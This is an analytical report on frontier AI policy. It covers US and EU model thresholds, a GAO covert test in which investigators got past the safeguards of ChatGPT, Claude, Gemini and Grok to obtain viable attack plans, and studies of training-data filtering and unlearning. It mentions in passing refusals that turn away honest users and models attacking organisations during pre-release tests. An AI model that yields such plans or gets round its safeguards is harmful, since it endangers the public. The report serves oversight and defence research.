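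The June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covered jobs, education and research as well as dangerous models. Called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), it would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte then introduced the part about dangerous models separately on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

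The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) borrows heavily from California's SB 53 but would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, its use inside the company or even its development if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

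The FRONTIER Act would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like a response to the Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic in June. The act might not have prevented that order, because an administration could say its concern was foreign access rather than an imminent catastrophe. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The June order lasted about three weeks, so a provisional order of the same length might never come before a judge.

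#### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

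Anthropic then circulated its own draft, under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The department would need to show "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model, on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and that Anthropic said it would reconsider the risk thresholds.

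S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act will both lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But the party's leaders have not even decided whether to create a special committee for AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

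### The triggers and duties side by side

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Computing power (operations) | Harm | Type of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Revoked January 2025 | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for biological data | Serious risk to security, no number | Substantially lowering the barrier to CBRN weapons; powerful cyberattacks |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Over 10^26, and cost over $100 million | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Enabling a CBRN weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure |
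| SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and code | In force | Over 10^25 creates a presumption | No number | Significantly lowering barriers to CBRN weapons or cyberattacks |
| S. 2938 | Proposed | Over 10^26 | No number | None; tests look for "a risk of weaponization", among other things |
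| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Over 10^26 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Assistance that is not publicly available" with a CBRN or cyber weapon |

The five that are still live impose these main duties:

| Text | Who must act | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | All frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents; larger companies publish and follow a safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
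| RAISE Act | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
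| S. 2938 | Anyone who makes, owns or substantially modifies a covered model | Take part in federal testing; hand over materials on request | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | All frontier developers, with more duties for two larger tiers | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours; larger companies also pay for outside audits | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

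The FRONTIER Act sorts companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the government. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI. It must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge at least every six months whether its precautions are good enough. Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

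### Computing power

A developer can estimate the computing power before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the model's weights) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and parts of words). That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below all the American ones.

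This is a convenient trigger because the developer knows in advance whether it will apply and the government can check the figure against hardware records. It also spares small companies from testing models that almost certainly aren't dangerous. (The FRONTIER Act as printed gives its threshold as "10✖26" operations, which would be 260. The drafters must have meant 10^26.)

But computing power does not measure danger. GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's Zero Energy range every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, yet both are presumably well above 10^26 operations, so the laws would put them in the same category. A biology model trained on genetic sequences could be far below the threshold and still be worrying. Biden's order therefore gave such models a threshold a thousand times lower, but none of the later American texts kept it.

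The threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today and that number halves every year, it will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A developer could then build a model with that ability without triggering any of the American laws or bills. A company can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and none of these texts clearly includes the computing power used for the large model in the small model's total.

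Regulators would therefore need to be able to lower the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act only lets them raise it. It tells the official in charge to choose the number that best captures the models presenting catastrophic risk, but setting it below 10^26 would require a new law from Congress. S. 2938 allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve. The European approach is better because the Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities are alarming.

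A computing threshold is still useful as an easy way to choose which models to test. It goes wrong mainly when a law treats models below the threshold as safe.

### Harm

Most people want to prevent harm, but a law triggered by deaths would apply only after an attack. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act instead refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm, so someone has to estimate a probability. Neither specifies how high it must be. If each of ten developers had a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people, any one of them could argue that its risk was not material. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 1% a year.

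A fixed damage threshold for a single incident also leaves out harm spread across many smaller ones. If criminals used a model in 1,000 ransomware attacks that cost $5 million each, the total damage would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come near $1 billion. The June draft had no single-incident requirement, so those attacks might have counted. Obernolte's later bill added the requirement, which SB 53 also has.

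The FRONTIER Act also defines what counts as enough protection. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. In symbols, the model passes if:

B > p × H

Here B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Most people would probably not find that risk acceptable, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. Optimistic forecasts of a model's usefulness would also make the test easier to pass. It would be better to ask whether the developer could reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost.

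### Help that is not publicly available

The third trigger is meant to keep a developer from being held responsible for a catastrophe if its chatbot only repeated what is in every chemistry textbook. The FRONTIER Act counts only "assistance that is not publicly available". It also excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model).

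The test is hard to apply when a model combines public facts, as Howard Morland did in his article on the hydrogen bomb. A model might take one fact from each of 40 papers and arrange them into a plan that nobody has published. The developer passes if the test applies to each fact separately, since each is public, but the plan as a whole is new, and Judge Warren would probably have judged it as a whole. The bill does not specify whether the test applies to the separate facts or the whole plan, although the phrase "in a substantially similar form" suggests the whole plan.

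Practical advice is even harder to classify. If a novice sends a model a photograph of a failed experiment, the general principle behind the answer may be in a textbook, but no textbook describes that particular experiment. A strict reading of "not publicly available" would cover nearly all personal advice, because it is written for one person, while a loose reading would cover hardly any.

The test also depends on the source of the help, while uplift is the difference the help makes. Much of the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured may have come from finding the right paper, and the exclusion appears to protect public papers.

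SB 1047 had a better exclusion, which covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. Facts that take a specialist months to find and put together would not be excluded, even if each is in a library. SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" is also useful because testers can compare a model's answers with an expert's. But SB 53 excludes public information in the same way as the FRONTIER Act, so it has the same problem with the 40 papers.

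The FRONTIER Act's exclusion does not count information available only from other foundation models, so a developer could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. This would prevent the series of small increases that Bengio and colleagues worry about. The main definition has no such limit, so a developer could argue that help anyone can get from an open-weight model is already "publicly available" and therefore not covered.

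SB 53 and the June draft cover a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal guided the model step by step might fall outside both. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by also covering help with cyber weapons.

### One model under all the triggers

Imagine a model called Kestrel. Its developer has annual revenue of $200 million and has spent $600 million on AI in three years. Kestrel took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. It is poor at hacking but good at biology. In a trial with a harmless laboratory task, 30% of novices succeed with Kestrel and 10% without it. All its advice comes from published papers, but no publication combines that advice.

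The developer then gives Kestrel a lot more training to improve its customer service, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The biology results are the same in a second trial.

| Text | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Probably a dual-use model, but no report due | Developer must report |
| SB 1047 | Not covered | Covered if training cost over $100 million |
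| SB 53 | Not covered | Public report on the model, and incident reports |
| RAISE Act | Not covered | Main duties don't apply, because revenue is too low |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk, if offered in Europe | The same |
| S. 2938 | Not covered | Must join federal testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Public report and incident reports; emergency order possible |

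The extra training changes the result in five of the seven rows, although it doesn't affect the danger. The trial, the only real evidence of danger, changes the result only under the two texts that consider a model's abilities separately from its computing power: Biden's order, which is no longer in force, and the European law. Executive Order 14409 would not cover Kestrel either time because its benchmark measures only cyber capability.

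If a much richer company had made the same model, SB 53 would require a safety framework and the FRONTIER Act would require outside audits. The model is just as useful to someone trying to make a weapon when a small developer makes it, although it is reasonable to argue for stricter rules for large companies because they can afford the work and usually have more users.

Whether the government could use the FRONTIER Act to stop Kestrel would depend on the 40-papers problem, because the Act's legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes advice that counts as publicly available. If Kestrel's advice fell under that exclusion, the Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order, however good the trial's evidence was. If the developer had released the weights, even a valid order would come too late, because it would bind the developer and those acting with it but not a stranger who had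 already downloaded a copy.

### The case for approval before release

The best argument for mandatory approval is that a release may be impossible to undo, at least for an open-weight model, and evidence of harm arrives late. A developer earns the revenue from an early release but would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Aviation regulators require a new type of aircraft to be approved before an airline can carry passengers in it.

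Whether an AI company acts on safety concerns currently depends largely on its own choices, as events in September 2026 showed. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. The next day, as Lau and colleagues recount, the *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. A legal requirement would apply whether or not executives took such concerns seriously.

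The main difficulty with requiring approval before release is setting the standard of proof. Evidence as uncertain as that from Active Site's laboratory trial can't prove a frontier model either safe or dangerous, so a regulator would reject every such model if it required proof of safety and approve every one if it required proof of danger. Approval would also come too late to prevent accidents like those of summer 2026, when models attacked real organisations during pre-release tests.

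Cyber capability is a better candidate because tests are quick and a model's success against a defended network is fairly clear evidence. There is also a good case for requiring approval before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, because that is the one decision nobody can reverse. For a closed model, an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act may be enough if the government learns of the danger in time.

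### The case for transparency alone

Transparency duties require a company to state its danger thresholds, publish its test results and report what goes wrong, so that others can compare the three. Nobody has to agree on how dangerous is too dangerous, which suits a field where the evidence changes every few months. These duties also don't restrict defenders' access to new models, and they give officials less opportunity to favour companies they like.

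A law can add penalties even when companies have already promised to disclose. In September, the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that included independent auditors. A company that breaks such a promise may be embarrassed, but under SB 53 it can be fined for violating its published framework. California has since made qualified assessors easier to identify. Lau and colleagues describe two laws, also signed in September, that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors.

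A company can comply with these rules by publishing a vague framework and following it. Developers may also black out trade secrets and security details, which are often what an outsider most needs to see. Some fines are also too small to matter. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to its full duties. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would be a much stronger deterrent, since a year-long violation could cost $365 million.

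Disclosure under SB 53 doesn't prevent the sale of a dangerous model. A developer could honestly report that its model gave novices excellent help with a biological weapon, and the law would still allow the developer to sell it.

### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They want governments to reform institutions so that they can cope.

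Resilience has a major advantage over every law in the tables because it needs no trigger. DNA screening and software updates work against an attacker with any model, including one unknown to American and European regulators. Restrictions on a closed model help only until a similar open-weight model appears, so someone has to strengthen defences before then.

The argument for resilience is weaker where defences are slow or cannot limit the harm enough. Vaccines take months to develop and distribute, and no amount of preparation makes a nuclear explosion tolerable, although guarding nuclear material can prevent one. Attackers may also adapt faster than the institutions defending against them. A company may take years to reorganise around AI, but a small criminal group can start using a new model the day it is released. This difference in speed is a reason to spend more on resilience but not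 to rely on it alone.

Resilience also tends to be no one's responsibility. A law on frontier models places duties on a few rich companies, while resilience requires work from thousands of hospitals, water companies and laboratories, many of which can't afford it. Governments would have to pay for much of this work or make it compulsory, as the European Commission has proposed to do with DNA screening. These organisations would also need to know what to prepare for, so there is good reason to combine spending on resilience with a duty on developers to report what their models can do.

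## The US government's covert test of four public chatbots

Disclosure laws deal mostly with what a model can do, but what the public can get from it also depends on its safeguards, which companies usually test themselves. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which became public on 18 November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. The safeguards on all four responded, but the investigators got past them.

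### The safeguards on a closed model

Developers train some refusals into the model itself. After it has learned from its main body of text, they train it further on sample requests and reinforce the replies they want. This stops most people who simply ask for something dangerous, but how well it works varies greatly between developers. GovConExec, a trade publication for government contractors, reports that in CAISI's tests DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious jailbreak prompts and American models to 8%.

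Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes turn down honest users by mistake. In an earlier briefing on malicious use, GAO noted that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. A toxicologist, a crime novelist and a poisoner may all ask about the same poison, and stricter training will make the model refuse the first two more often.

Classifiers run alongside the model. One can check a question before the model answers, and another can check the answer, because an innocent-looking question sometimes draws out a harmful reply. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the whole model. Classifiers do cause some delay for honest users and wrongly block some of their conversations. When dangerous conversations are rare, most flags can be wrong, as with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. It therefore makes sense to keep the strictest classifiers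 for a few subjects, as Anthropic does under ASL-3.

Account monitoring can catch patterns that don't show in any single message, such as someone returning to the same refused subject every evening for a week. The provider can then limit the account, suspend it or call the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy. Someone writing a violent novel or confiding a frightening thought may not expect a stranger to read it.

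Monitoring also limits how often someone can try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusals miss 10% of dangerous requests and classifiers miss 5% of the ones that remain. If the misses are independent and a person makes n requests:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.05)ⁿ

Someone who can make 200 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. If the provider suspends the account after 20 requests, the chance falls to 10%. Real safeguards combined are less effective than this suggests, because the classifier will often miss the same dangerous requests that the model misses. A suspended user may also be able to open another account.

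#### Access for verified professionals

Companies can reduce the burden on professionals by checking who they are and why they need the information, then loosening the restrictions on their accounts. Anthropic does this for security specialists and OpenAI for life-science organisations. The same approach would suit others who have good reasons to ask questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer for a stranger, such as bomb-disposal officers, mining engineers, poison specialists and people who protect power grids.

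Some of these people would be easy to verify. A company can look up a doctor in a professional register or confirm with a fire department that someone works on its bomb squad. A freelance safety consultant, or an engineer in a country with no public register, would find it much harder to qualify. Applicants also have to give a private company details about their identity and work.

Verified accounts create a risk because anyone who steals one also gets its looser restrictions. Companies can limit the damage by loosening restrictions only on the subject a person works on, so that a grid engineer's account, for example, wouldn't get franker answers about explosives.

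None of this protects against someone running an altered open-weight model at home. Officials have shown members of Congress models with the refusal mechanism disabled, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the study as the senior minority-party member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Its purpose was to describe how people could misuse commercially available AI in ways that threaten national security or cause economic harm. GAO worked on it from December 2025 to October 2026, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

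GAO tested the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: building an improvised explosive device to cause mass casualties, and attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the platforms A to D. The public report doesn't match the letters to the products, so readers can't use it to rank the companies.

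*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) says the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They used individual accounts, which were free at first, and later paid for subscriptions on three of the platforms to get higher usage limits. GAO planned to stop each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it did not. Each test took less than 12 hours, though GAO warns that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

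The safeguards responded on every platform by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. GAO did not publish how its investigators got past them.

#### How GAO judged feasibility

According to Brinsa, GAO used "viable" to mean that the information would probably be enough for someone to attempt the attack, not that the attack would succeed. The investigators asked experts which parts they could safely check. They consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, checked whether materials were available, and visited sites. They did not build a device or attack anything, and they could not verify every step.

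The site visits give this study an advantage over the biological planning trials, in which experts could only judge what was on paper. Mascaro reports that the visits also revealed some mistakes in the plans. GAO evidently did not think the mistakes made the plans unworkable, though someone who relied on the plans without checking them might have failed.

Another weakness of GAO's method was that its investigators and experts knew everything they were checking came from a chatbot, because GAO had no plans made without AI to mix in. That could have made them more willing to call a plan viable, or more suspicious of it. In Amazon's planning trial, the experts who scored the plans did not know which ones involved AI.

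### The companies' replies

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to make each release safer. All four told GAO they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

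These improvements may be real, since frontier models can change a lot in several months. But the companies were describing their own work, and GAO has not published a repeat test. The simplest way to check would be to run the same test on the current versions without warning the companies.

SpaceXAI also objected that GAO had used a paid American account, which it said had a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). This is a weak reason to discount the result, because an attacker can buy a subscription as easily as an investigator can, although someone planning a crime might avoid leaving payment details that could help the police identify them later.

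OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policies, Brinsa reports. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because a person needs only a few bad answers to make a plan work, and answers that are acceptable separately may be dangerous together. Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb also raised the second problem. Companies that measure safeguards one response at a time should also have someone judge what a user could do with the whole conversation.

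### What the test shows about safeguards

The study is good evidence that safeguards on widely used products could fail against ordinary-looking users with no special access. It is weaker evidence of how often they fail, because GAO tested each platform only once. Failures in all four tests would be unlikely if the average failure rate were below about 47%, but a single failure on any one platform is compatible with a rate as low as 5%.

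The investigators looked like ordinary users, but they were professionals with time, expert advice and a reason to persist. A typical angry person might have given up after the first refusal. However, GAO describes its methods as common, which suggests that the necessary skill is not rare. An earlier test also suggests this. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots, and GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten helped them plan violence.

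#### Safeguards that responded too late

The investigators already had the information by the time three companies acted. One suspended the investigators' account after GAO's tests had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, but GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors, according to Brinsa.

Late detection can still be useful if the company tells someone who can intervene. A suspended user may still have the plan, but the police might reach them before they carry it out. According to Raw Story, Hassan wants to require companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. Such a rule would need a carefully chosen threshold for reporting, or police could miss the few important reports among the false alarms.

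Hassan is also due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to hold hearings. She wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards. GAO noted in its earlier briefing that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured, so "adequate" can't mean impossible to bypass. A workable standard might specify how long a safeguard must withstand a skilled tester and how quickly the company must notice the attempt.

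Existing laws do little about GAO's bombing scenario. California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems acting without human control. The kinds of weapons help they cover don't include a chatbot's advice on bombing a crowd, even if the attack killed more than 50 people.

#### Why the test did not measure uplift

The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether someone could have found the same material with a search engine. They are right that, without one, the study can't measure uplift. GAO says the information was not new, but that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours, when the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. That estimate may be fair, but GAO did not publish a timed test of people working without AI.

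GAO could have arranged a control group without much difficulty by having other investigators work on the same scenarios for the same number of hours with only a search engine. But with four tests in each group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if every search-engine test had failed. A useful comparison would need many more tests, which GAO could run more cheaply than a laboratory trial.

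Saving an attacker time also doesn't necessarily raise the chance of success. Someone who would have finished a plan anyway may gain only convenience. The danger is greater if people who would have given up after a week of searching can now finish in an evening, because the number of attempts then rises. This matters for conventional attacks, which take less skill than CBRN attacks and less often require rare materials. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada have already used AI to plan mass shootings. It is unclear whether they could have done the same without it.

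### Whether CBRN safeguards would hold

GAO's result is probably a poor guide to how easily someone could get help with a nuclear or biological weapon. Companies have put their strongest protections on those subjects, and Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers were not designed for either of GAO's scenarios. A platform that failed the bombing test might do much better on a question about a pathogen. GAO did not test this, and the four companies' protections may differ considerably.

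The stronger protections may still not be secure. UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some had become much harder to defeat. In Zhang and colleagues' study of novices doing biology tasks, most participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards, though asking for help with benchmark questions is less suspicious than asking for help with a weapon.

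AISI's testers often have help that an attacker wouldn't. For AISI's work on biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, and access to internal monitoring systems, according to CyberScoop. This help makes it easier to find and fix flaws, but the tests don't show what a stranger with an ordinary account could achieve. A covert test like GAO's would be better evidence of that, and it could use harmless tasks that trigger the same classifiers.

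Account monitoring might also be more effective against a biological project, because the work is slower. GAO's investigators had what they needed in less than 12 hours, so a suspension after the test came too late. Someone who kept asking a chatbot for help over eight weeks, the length of Active Site's laboratory trial, would give the provider many more chances to notice them.

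## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering hazardous material from its training data. They can also try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model through further training, which is called unlearning. Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring leave the knowledge in the model and are meant to stop people from getting it out. Filtering and unlearning matter most for open-weight models, because once developers publish the weights, they can't add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded.

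Filtering training data has worked better than unlearning in most public experiments. It removed much of the hazardous knowledge that researchers tested for, did little damage to the model's other knowledge, and lasted longer. But the experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models, and a model that never learned a fact may still be able to look it up.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

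*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough public tests of filtering training data. Researchers from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They compared the models trained on filtered text with one trained on the unfiltered text.

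Their filter had two stages. The first used a list of keywords that another language model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set, which cleared about 92% of documents with very little computation. A small classifier then checked the rest and let the harmless ones in. The researchers had trained it on nearly 200,000 examples, some labelled by experts, to tell hazardous biology from ordinary text.

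The strict version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The looser version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% of the documents there. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

#### What the models no longer knew

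O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). They found that a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four possible answers, while random guessing should score 25%. Their unfiltered model scored about 50%, which on its own would be poor evidence that it knew much.

They therefore made two harder tests. One left out every question that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did worse on it than the unfiltered model but still showed some knowledge, or some skill at multiple-choice tests. The other test scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare them, and on this one the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no overall loss in common sense, reading comprehension or subjects outside biology.

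The researchers also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, hoping this would protect it better than ignorance. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough of the subject's vocabulary from the false documents to guess well.

#### How long the effect lasted

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models would continue to lack the knowledge by training them further on the kind of material that had been left out. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. They also still lacked the knowledge after further training on harmless text, which matters because companies often adapt open models to their own work.

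The result is better described as a long delay in acquiring dangerous knowledge than as a permanent barrier to it. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, went further than the experiment supports when he said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The 300 million tokens were only about 0.06% of the 550 billion in the original training, and the tests measured answers to questions, which are a poor guide to what someone could do in a laboratory.

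The models were also small. By the usual estimate, training one took:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 operations

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models with about 1/4,400 of the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 applies. They say the models are not competitive even with other open models of the same size.

### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while O'Brien and colleagues had filtered only for biology. Their model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and they found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, programming or prose.

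Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The figure is correct but less impressive than it sounds. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, the unfiltered version knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered version about 8%. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can remove some knowledge when the model has little to begin with, but it provides little evidence about the effect on a model that knows most of the answers.

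The work on classifiers may be more useful to other developers. Chen and colleagues compared six methods on artificial documents they had generated. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model that had scored nearly as well. When they added the expensive classifier as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. Anthropic had a similar problem when it moved its nuclear classifier from artificial prompts to real conversations.

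*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes the two teams' results as similar. Both found that a filter can reduce hazardous knowledge without affecting most other abilities. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the reduction would survive further training, and that durability is the main reason to prefer filtering for an open-weight model.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to an existing model. If testers find a dangerous ability a month before release, retraining on filtered text may cost too much, while unlearning is comparatively cheap. "The WMDP Benchmark" (2024) introduced an unlearning method along with a set of test questions, which researchers have since used widely to compare methods.

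Some methods run training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting hazardous text. Others find where the model represents the knowledge and disrupt it. O'Brien and colleagues used one such method, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous material while trying to preserve its processing of everything else. Without further training, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, scoring slightly better on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the one that scored answers separately.

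Earlier safeguards added after training typically failed within several hundred steps of further training. One explanation is that they change how a model uses its knowledge but leave most of that knowledge in place. Researchers have sometimes restored knowledge that a model appeared to have lost. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, because models aren't organised in a way that lets anyone cut out one subject cleanly.

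A low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. A government tester would need to examine modified copies as well as the original, as President Biden's 2024 memorandum asked the Department of Energy to do for nuclear risks. Unlearning can still be worthwhile for a closed model, because users can't alter the weights and the developer has other safeguards.

### Experiments from 2026

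Rathi, at Anthropic, and Radford, an independent researcher, have since tested whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models that small contain too little knowledge about weapons to give a useful result, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

The researchers filtered individual tokens, so a model could learn from most of a document without learning from its medical passages. This was far more effective at keeping out medical knowledge than filtering whole documents, and it did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect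 on larger models.

Slowing a frontier model's learning by a factor of 7,000 would not be enough to make it ignorant of medicine. Training the 1.8-billion-parameter model took roughly 4 × 10^20 operations, assuming the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A filtered model trained with 10^26 operations and slowed by that factor would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10^22 operations, about 37 times as many as the small model used. The factor would probably be much larger for a frontier model if the trend continued, but someone would have to train one with filtered data to find out.

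Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one.

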